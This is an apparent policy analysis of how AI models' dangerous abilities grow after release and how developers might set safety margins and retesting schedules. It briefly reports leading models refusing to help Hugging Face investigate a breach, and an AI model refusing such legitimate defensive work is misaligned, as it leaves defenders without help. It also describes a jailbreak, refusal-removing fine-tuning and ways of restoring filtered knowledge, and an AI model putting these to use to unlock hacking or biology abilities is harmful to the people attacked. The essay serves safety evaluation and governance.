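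The companies scored worse on taking post-training enhancements into account. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes that affect risk, such as the falling cost of elicitation. Google DeepMind was one of the two exceptions. It also received half marks for saying that it might update its safeguards in response to monitoring after release.

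These scores measure only companies' written policies, and a company may test more thoroughly than its policy requires. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since then. Still, a policy that doesn't mention later enhancements gives outsiders no reason to assume the company has allowed for them.

### What a developer can observe and reverse

The margin a model needs depends on what its developer can do after release. The table compares four forms of release.

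| Form of release | What the developer can observe | What it can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Only what users choose to share | Almost nothing |
| General access through the developer's servers | Requests and answers | Access, features and usage limits |
| Staged access, widened step by step | The same, from a smaller group at first | The latest step, before more people depend on it |
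| Restricted access for selected organisations | Use by known customers | Any customer's access |

In the hacking example, suppose the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and will test the model again after six months. The margin has to cover only the 5 points that people are likely to find by then, so the developer could release a model scoring 52 and reconsider later. A developer that published the weights would need to allow for the full 12 points, and for any error in that estimate.

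Davidson and colleagues likewise think developers need smaller margins if they monitor how people use a model and can stop risky enhancements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 policy, describes misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale. This reasoning is plausible for fraud, which usually involves many small offences. It is less reassuring for an attack that has to succeed only once, because cutting off the attacker afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

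Developers also see less of how their models are used than the table might suggest. A scaffold can run on the user's computer and send the model many small requests that each look harmless. A request to find and fix a software flaw looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or someone planning to attack it.

Restricted access makes misuse less likely, but it also limits what the developer learns. A few trusted organisations won't try everything the public would, so a preview without incidents is only weak evidence that general release would be safe.

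### The restriction and release of Claude Mythos

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to the company, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The UK AI Security Institute found it was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

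On June 9, nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026) and no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 has safeguards that send questions about certain sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside it, and *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as the version with limits on what users can do.

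The later release doesn't show that the restriction in April was a mistake, because Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that Anthropic lacked, or didn't yet trust, in April. The restriction gave the company time to build those safeguards and its partners time to repair flaws before more people could search for them.

Anthropic had already seen the model find and exploit serious flaws, which put the model above the danger level, so the restriction also didn't depend on a forecast of latent capability. A safety margin matters for a model just below that level, but for a model above it, the decision to release depends on whether the safeguards will hold. People can find new ways around safeguards after release, just as they find new abilities.

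In June the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by turning both models off for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government was responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on June 30, after its researchers tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong".

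A company can withdraw and restore access to models that run on its own servers. In this episode, Anthropic switched two models off for everyone and restored them in under three weeks, which nobody could have done with published weights. But withdrawing access can also be very disruptive. Every customer lost access because of a single method whose importance was in dispute.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for judging such discoveries. It takes account of how much ability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it applies, how easily someone could use it for harm and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a similar scaffold, in reasonable time and without extra expert help. A shared scale could have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure what the jailbreak added.

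### Whether margins hold back useful models

A fair objection to safety margins is that they withhold real benefits because of abilities that nobody has demonstrated. In the hacking example, a model that scores 52 and gains at most 4 points would never reach the danger level, but a 12-point margin would still restrict it. Restrictions can also harm security, because defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI gives this as a reason for deploying models like Astra broadly.

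The objection is strongest when the margin decides between full release and no release. A developer can instead restrict the dangerous topics and leave the rest of the model available, as with Fable 5. If the forecast is too high, users lose only some answers about security and biology for a while. Anthropic's policy also allows exemptions for trusted users, so defenders lose less.

Developers can also limit speculation by basing each ability's margin on evidence about that ability, since a single margin would probably be too wide for some abilities and too narrow for others. Better elicitation has helped most where results are easy to check, which is usually true of hacking but not of biological advice. This gives developers some reason to set a wider margin for hacking than for biology, all else equal, but biological weapons could do more harm, which argues for more caution there.

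Competition complicates the decision to release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Its current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

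Withholding one model does little once an equally capable rival is widely available. On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. It also completed a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. But if every company uses this argument to justify a release, each can narrow its safety margin because the others have. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring approval from its board and an independent trust when comparisons with other developers play a major role in a decision to proceed.

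### Who is responsible for systems built on a model

Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting one model is necessary but not sufficient, because offensive ability belongs to the whole system, including the scaffold and the way people test it. In their experiment, a system built around a very small model found all nine flaws that they had planted in a program, but the model couldn't trigger any of them without the system's hand-made components.

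This is weak evidence of unused capability in small models, because conventional security tools did nearly all the work and the researchers had refined the system on the same nine flaws. They also cite a stronger example, AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better scaffolds. It used an open-weight model and 192 graphics processors for a week and found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Restricting the most advanced closed models wouldn't have prevented this.

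Riegler and colleagues accept the objection that access restrictions gain time. They also concede that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restrictions, since a developer that can't predict what others will elicit has good reason to limit who can try. The same gap means the developer's tests will miss some of what other people build. The two objections therefore support both restricting dangerous models where that still helps and assessing powerful systems separately.

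Goemans and colleagues would give part of this responsibility to companies whose systems add substantially to a model's abilities, such as the maker of a coding agent that far outperforms its base model. Finding these few companies among the many that build on AI models would be hard. Model developers would still have to test with standard scaffolds and tell system builders what those tests covered.

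The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but a company that draws out unused capability in someone else's model may not count as one. Under guidance from July 2025, it becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, and the most compute-intensive fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey used about 10%, so every technique they examined would fall below the limit.

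Riegler and colleagues propose that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do, which in many cases is whoever builds the scaffold. They don't expect attackers to comply, so the duty would apply to companies, testers and buyers who publish or rely on claims about what a system can do. The model's developer would publish its results as a lower bound on the model's capability and disclose the elicitation methods it used. It would also keep monitoring use where it can, and test most thoroughly before any release it can't reverse.

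## Why published weights make the question harder

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers. But anyone who has saved the files can keep running them or upload them elsewhere. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had about 410,000 downloads in one month, according to its Hugging Face page. Other people had already posted 37 compressed versions of it and three fine-tuned ones.

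### What the developer gives up

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model or ban anyone from using it. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can't limit fine-tuning, so people can train the model on any data and remove its refusals.

Enhancements to a model keep accumulating for as long as copies of it exist. Suppose the average discovery time for a model's latent gain is one year, and a company retires the model from its servers after 18 months. People will have found 78% of the gain by then, and the rest will stay hidden. If the company had published the weights, people could go on to find the rest. The total gain could also grow, because computing gets cheaper and people can fine-tune an old model on the output of newer ones, as Orca's developers did with GPT-4's explanations.

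A test done before a model's weights are published therefore has to account for every method developed later, while a test of a hosted model needs to stay valid only until the next test. Developers of closed models can't ignore this problem entirely, since someone could steal their weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but thought that security at some companies might not stop a sophisticated attacker.

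### What two months of extra training added

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training.

Z.ai's model became much better at hacking. Its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, and from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks but wrote that this ability still developed faster than it expected, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

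A test of GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench in June would have shown less than half of what its base model could do two months later, after extra training. Some owners of the weights might not have been able to produce the same improvement. Z.ai has skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, and the extra training may have cost more than 10% of the original training cost, the most that Lifland and colleagues allow for an enhancement. A government or a large company could probably have done it.

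### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the risk, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

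They made a version that almost never refused and trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on expert datasets and had it practise searching the web. For hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

The model improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. In OpenAI's tests, it beat the company's closed model o3 by a point on one benchmark and scored lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

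The hacking training made little difference. Without hints, the model failed every simulated network attack, as did o3. Other methods, including choosing among several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

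OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached the High threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to publish.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, because it started from what an attacker could afford. But it covered only the methods of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their scaffolds were simple, and that they didn't try to teach the model material OpenAI had filtered out of its pre-training data. The hacking result is probably the least likely to last. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach, and later training or a better scaffold might fix these.

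### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss a subject may still contain a lot of knowledge about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strictest filter removed all of these, while a milder one used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

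The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the missing subject, they scored close to chance when they weren't shown possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about that subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models recovered much less of the knowledge than models with other safeguards. Developers usually add those safeguards after pre-training, and attackers can undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of them.

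The test was long by the standards of earlier research but small compared with what a well-funded attacker could do. The 305 million tokens were about 0.06% of the original training data, and each fine-tuning run took 17 hours on two processors. An attacker who spent 10% of the original training cost could use about 180 times as many tokens. That much relevant text would be hard to find, so the attacker might run out of data before running out of money.

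Filtering only some of the biology text out of training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction, and found no clear difference in their biology performance. The model may have learned enough from the remaining half.

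In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This removed as much of the unwanted ability as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that a filtered model does about as well in medicine as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. This is roughly a compute-equivalent gain in reverse. Filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because released models are usually much larger than experimental ones.

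The main weakness is that users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it successfully. A second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, likewise warns that search tools may restore abilities that developers kept out of training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the documents without the model. That is a good answer for isolated facts, but a capable model might also help the person combine and apply them.

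Filtering also suits factual knowledge better than general skills. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with short questions, not laboratory work. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove from a general-purpose model.

### What an unlocked ability adds to the danger

Publishing the weights of a model that can do something dangerous adds little risk if another open-weight model can already do it. Bengio and colleagues define a release's "marginal risk" as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. If the ability is latent, the release has to be compared with the models available when people unlock the ability, not those available on release day.

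Suppose the best other open-weight models gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the recent pace at the frontier. Suppose also that one order of magnitude of latent gain is worth 10 points and takes a year on average to discover. The table shows how long a newly published model with a total latent gain of L orders of magnitude would stay ahead of the others.

| Lead on release day | No later gain | L = 1 | L = 2 |
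|---|---|---|---|
| None | never ahead | never ahead | 9 months |
| 2 points | 2 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| 8 points | 7 months | 12 months | 21 months |

These times are probably too long, because new methods usually improve the other models too. Still, latent capability can turn a brief lead into one of a year or more, so a comparison on release day can greatly understate the marginal risk. It can also overstate that risk, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which didn't fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

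Small steps can also add up to a large one. If ten developers each publish a model 2 points better than the last, the level rises by 20 points, even though no single release adds much. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. In August 2025, one of OpenAI's reassurances was that gpt-oss remained below o3. Less than six months later, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about level with o3's 147.

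Closed models are an imperfect baseline for the risk of published ones because a closed model's developer can monitor users and block some requests, even if both models have the same ability. Calling the two equally risky assumes that attackers can easily get past those safeguards.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The latest estimate for hacking, from October 2026, is that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's most recent estimate for general ability, from May 2026, is that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be closer to seven months, so conversions between points and months are only approximate.

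Government testers have found similar lags in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports CAISI's assessment of V4-Pro. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

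| Source | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Signal and Syntax, on CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
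| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

Public benchmarks may overstate the ability of open models if developers trained them for those tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark.

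Poor elicitation can instead make the lag look too long. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune its methods to them. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Using more compute at inference can also narrow the gap. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

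Open models can be cheap enough to make this practical. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One attempt with Opus therefore costs as much as about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far in each attempt.

The lag also varies by task. The UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July, four days before the planned release of its weights. It completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, later published the weights, as TechInformed reports.

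These evaluations mostly measured the models as their developers supplied them. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Neither government has published a test of these models like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning, so the lags don't show how much capability a well-funded attacker could add.

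### How fast defences improve

The danger from a fixed ability also depends on the defences against it. An old model that can exploit a known flaw becomes less dangerous once everyone has repaired the flaw. In the hacking example from the previous section, the model crosses the danger level of 60 points after about 13 months if defences stay the same.

If better defences raise the danger level by one point a year, the model crosses it after about 19 months and falls back below it after a little under four years. At two points a year, the model never reaches it, so a small change in how fast defences improve can determine whether latent capability ever becomes dangerous.

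The lag between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI points out. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open models catch up. But a fix protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn a browser's published security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

Biological defences usually take longer to build. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling medicines, but note there is little evidence on how well these would work against AI-assisted attacks. A developer therefore has less reason to count on future defences when it publishes a model with dangerous biological abilities.

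### What open weights add to discovery and defence

Publishing weights lets many more people look for what a model can do. This makes it more likely that someone will find useful abilities and dangerous flaws, though Bengio and colleagues caution that there is no guarantee. People can adapt a model to languages or professions its developer knows little about, and hospitals or firms can run it without sending private data to another company.

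Outsiders can also keep trying new methods on a published model for years, which they can no longer do with the original GPT-3. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effect of the missing data.

Having the weights makes government testing easier too. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and tested it on nine benchmarks. For Kimi K3, whose weights weren't yet public, the two governments ran only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

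Defenders gain from the same enhancements as attackers. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after leading American models refused to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. The company has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Finding a dangerous ability in a published model earlier doesn't make publication reversible, however. Researchers can warn defenders and improve the tests for the next release, but they can't stop people from using the ability in existing copies.

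### Where supporters and critics disagree

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. It called the release an "open shield" for defenders, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model afterwards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, according to the deeplearning.ai article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both companies have a commercial interest, since open models compete with the access that OpenAI sells.

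Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports his view that companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He gives the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

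Delangue is right that a good defence can spread widely, but the browser experiment supports Papadatos's point about speed. Which effect is larger probably depends on the ability. Publishing weights is easier to justify when the ability helps people repair software quickly than when it helps someone make a pathogen.

The two sides also disagree about what withholding a model achieves. Supporters of publishing weights can point out that another developer may publish a similar model within months, and critics can answer that those months are useful to defenders. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly doesn't settle this, because it covers certain closed models but not open ones so far.

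A developer could offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Z.ai's two-week delay may have been long enough to fix obvious problems, but it was too short to learn much about latent capability. If the average discovery time is a year, people would find about 4% of the latent gain in two weeks, compared with 39% in six months. Waiting six months would also let other open models narrow the lead, which would lower the marginal risk, but the developer would lose much of the advantage of publishing first.

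## How often a released model should be tested again

When a developer hosts a model itself, the safety margin has to last only until the next test, plus the time it takes to respond. Companies and governments have adopted several post-release rules, but most set dates for reports rather than for new tests.

### The schedules in use

The table gives the current rules at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Document | What prompts another look | Released models covered | What must follow |
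|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Three to six months since the last report; a significantly more capable new model | All models in public use | A public report on capabilities, safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | New elicitation techniques; a significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning | Any whose earlier assessment no longer applies | Changes to tests "as needed"; for a change in release, a review by an internal safety group |
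| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Six months; further post-training, riskier uses or a serious incident | The most capable ones, for the six-month check | A decision on whether to update the model's report |

Anthropic's regular reports cover every model it offers to the public, old or new, though it may analyse similar models together. Anthropic has to give evaluation results for each model, but it doesn't necessarily have to test the model again, because its policy doesn't stop it from reusing results from before the release. The extra analyses it promises between reports are for models that are more capable or riskier than those it has already covered. If someone published a much better scaffold for an older Claude model, Anthropic could wait for the next regular report, and wouldn't have to try the scaffold even then.

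Of the three documents, only OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists new elicitation techniques as a reason to act, and it sets no deadline. Under the framework, staff watch for new techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed", which could mean rerunning tests on released models or only improving the tests for the next one.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with California's SB 53. When it published the framework, OpenAI (2026) explained that its older *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It has since said that it will revise the older framework.

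OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The first exception is hard to apply without a test, because a model with fixed weights will seem unchanged until someone tries the latest methods on it. The second saves work, but customers may keep using the older model for months.

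Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, say the company's framework, like those of other leading developers, focuses on assessing and reducing risks before release. They suggest that developers could evaluate models continuously, reassessing deployed ones whenever a new technique appears.

The law adds only limited requirements. Developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If companies can be fined for breaking a promise, they have a reason not to promise specific dates for retesting.

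OpenAI reviews its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months, but the review covers the document, not the models. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the harm may already have happened by the time they report.

### Why compute is a poor trigger after release

Earlier policies also linked new tests to growth in "effective compute", which combines the compute used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements.

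Neither company's current rules include a compute trigger, and neither company explains why in its change logs. One likely reason is that compute has become a worse guide to capability. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

Compute triggers make more sense during training, when the model itself is changing, than after release. A released model's training compute stays the same while people invent new prompts and scaffolds. Fine-tuning adds some compute, but usually far too little to double the total. A developer could convert a new method into effective compute, so that a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would set off a fourfold trigger. But measuring that gain would require testing the model with the method, which is the test the trigger was supposed to prompt.

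In 2024, Anthropic doubled the time allowed for enhancements to accumulate between tests, from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. It had completed its latest round of tests three days late, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation.

### Turning a margin into an interval

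Suppose later methods add g orders of magnitude of training compute a year to what people can get from a model. A safety margin of M, also expressed as a factor of training compute, then lasts for

interval in years = log₁₀(M) / g

A fivefold margin is about 0.7 orders of magnitude (log₁₀(5)), so at one order of magnitude a year it lasts about eight months. The table shows how many months three margins last at three of the yearly rates that Lifland and colleagues calculated under different assumptions.

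| Margin | 0.6 orders a year | 1 order a year | 1.6 orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The formula also gives the margin needed for a chosen testing interval. A developer that tests every six months needs a margin of about 2 at the slowest rate, 3 at the middle rate and 6 at the fastest.

The interval between tests has to leave enough time to finish the next test and build any new safeguard it shows is needed. If testing takes a month and building a safeguard takes two more, a developer whose margin lasts eight months should start the next test after five.

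The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six. If improvements after release are equivalent to ten times more training compute each year, an extra three months adds a further factor of about 1.8 before the next test. If the extra time also lets testers elicit at least 1.8 times as much capability, measured in training compute, the slower schedule leaves no more capability undetected than the faster one. Frequent but careless tests can therefore miss more capability than less frequent, careful ones.

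These intervals are illustrations, not recommendations. The yearly rates are rough estimates from 2023 and don't follow any single model. A danger level is also hard to express in training compute. Suppose a model scores 52 on a hacking test and the danger level is 60. To convert that 8-point margin into a factor of compute, the developer needs scores from comparable models of several sizes. Working in points may be simpler. If new methods add about 6 points a year, the margin lasts about 16 months.

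### Testing more often at first

A constant yearly rate implies evenly spaced tests, but discoveries probably slow down as a model ages. In the earlier illustration of diminishing returns, a model had one order of magnitude of latent gain, and the average discovery took a year. Suppose its developer wants to test each time people have probably added another fifth of an order of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6. If s is the gain that people have shown so far, L the total gain and τ the average discovery time, each test falls due at

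t = −τ ln(1 − s/L)

On this schedule, tests fall about 3, 6, 11 and 19 months after release, and the gap between them grows from less than three months to more than eight. If the latent gain were two orders of magnitude instead of one, the first test would be due after five or six weeks.

The developer won't know the size of the latent gain in advance, but it can adjust the schedule as results come in. It can test again sooner if the first tests find more than it expected, or wait longer if they find little. It can't wait indefinitely, because a year without discoveries doesn't rule out a sudden jump.

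The roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training, for example, would have exceeded a fivefold margin in one step. Developers can't predict when such discoveries will happen. If a new method appears at a random time, a developer that tests every six months will try it three months later on average, and up to six months later. Requiring a test whenever an important method appears could cut the delay to weeks.

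The developer still needs to test regularly, because some changes happen gradually. For example, the price of running a model a hundred times may fall a little every month until an attack that was too expensive at release becomes affordable. Small improvements to a scaffold can also add up, even if none seems important enough to prompt a test.

### A monitoring routine

A developer can respond to a new method only if somebody notices it. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching leaderboards for AI agents, including GAIA, SWE-bench and the hacking benchmark Cybench. They also recommend following research papers, GitHub, Reddit and X, and working with outside groups that track how people use and misuse models.

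Leaderboards may list the same model several times with different scaffolds, and a new entry far above the model's earlier scores suggests that someone has found a better way to run it. Most such entries won't affect safety. A reviewer can set aside methods that cost more than a likely attacker could pay, or that work only on one benchmark, and send the rest for testing. Attackers don't post their results there, so the developer also has to look for unusual methods in its own usage records.

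Testers then apply the method to models already in service. As in OpenAI's tests before release, they should use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A quick trial is a sensible start, but it can only detect large changes. On a test of 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about 7 points in either direction, so testers could notice a jump of 30 points but not one of 5. With 400 tasks, the typical error falls to about 2.5 points.

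The developer then compares the new score with the danger level and the margin. In the earlier hacking example, the danger level was 60, and a developer with a 12-point margin took precautions at 48. Suppose a model scored 45 before release and a new scaffold raises its score to 50. No test has shown a dangerous ability, but the model has passed the score at which the developer promised to act, so the developer adds safeguards. If the score had risen only to 47, the developer could have left the model as it was and held the next test sooner.

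It is best to decide on these responses before release, because restricting a popular model will seem much harder once customers depend on it. OpenAI already does part of this by recording why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. These conditions could include specific events, such as the publication of a scaffold that doubles the model's hacking score. OpenAI's safety group also has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop quickly.

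### What a developer can do about the result

A company that hosts the model can block certain requests, remove a tool, lower usage limits, restrict access to customers it has checked, or withdraw the model. It can often choose a measure that fits the discovery. For example, if a new attack method requires thousands of calls to the model, lower usage limits may stop most attackers without affecting ordinary customers, although a determined attacker could spread the calls over many accounts.

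If the weights are public, none of these measures affects existing copies. The developer can still warn people whose software is at risk, help them fix it, and ask hosting sites to remove the model. It can also use the finding when deciding whether to publish its next model.

Deciding how much of the finding to make public is also difficult. A detailed report helps defenders prepare, but attackers can also learn from it which free model to download and how to run it. Security researchers often give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a developer could similarly give defenders time before publishing the details. This works well when defenders can make a repair within weeks, but less well for biological weapons, where better defences may take years.

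Retesting a hosted model can therefore prevent harm directly, while retesting a published one mostly provides a warning.

### Who pays for testing old models

Developers have little commercial reason to spend money on models they have already replaced, but a large company can afford the computing needed to retest them. ARC Prize's run of GPT-6 Astra with the better scaffold cost about $19,000 on one benchmark. At that price, testing ten models on five benchmarks every quarter would cost about $3.8 million a year, and older models would probably cost less to run.

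Continuous monitoring can take much more compute, because the amount needed grows with use. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its own training runs and evaluations took about 20% as much compute as the runs and evaluations themselves.

Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests that skilled testers are likely to be scarcer than computing power. Some tests also need biologists or laboratory work, so a company can't easily repeat them for every old model each time a new scaffold appears.

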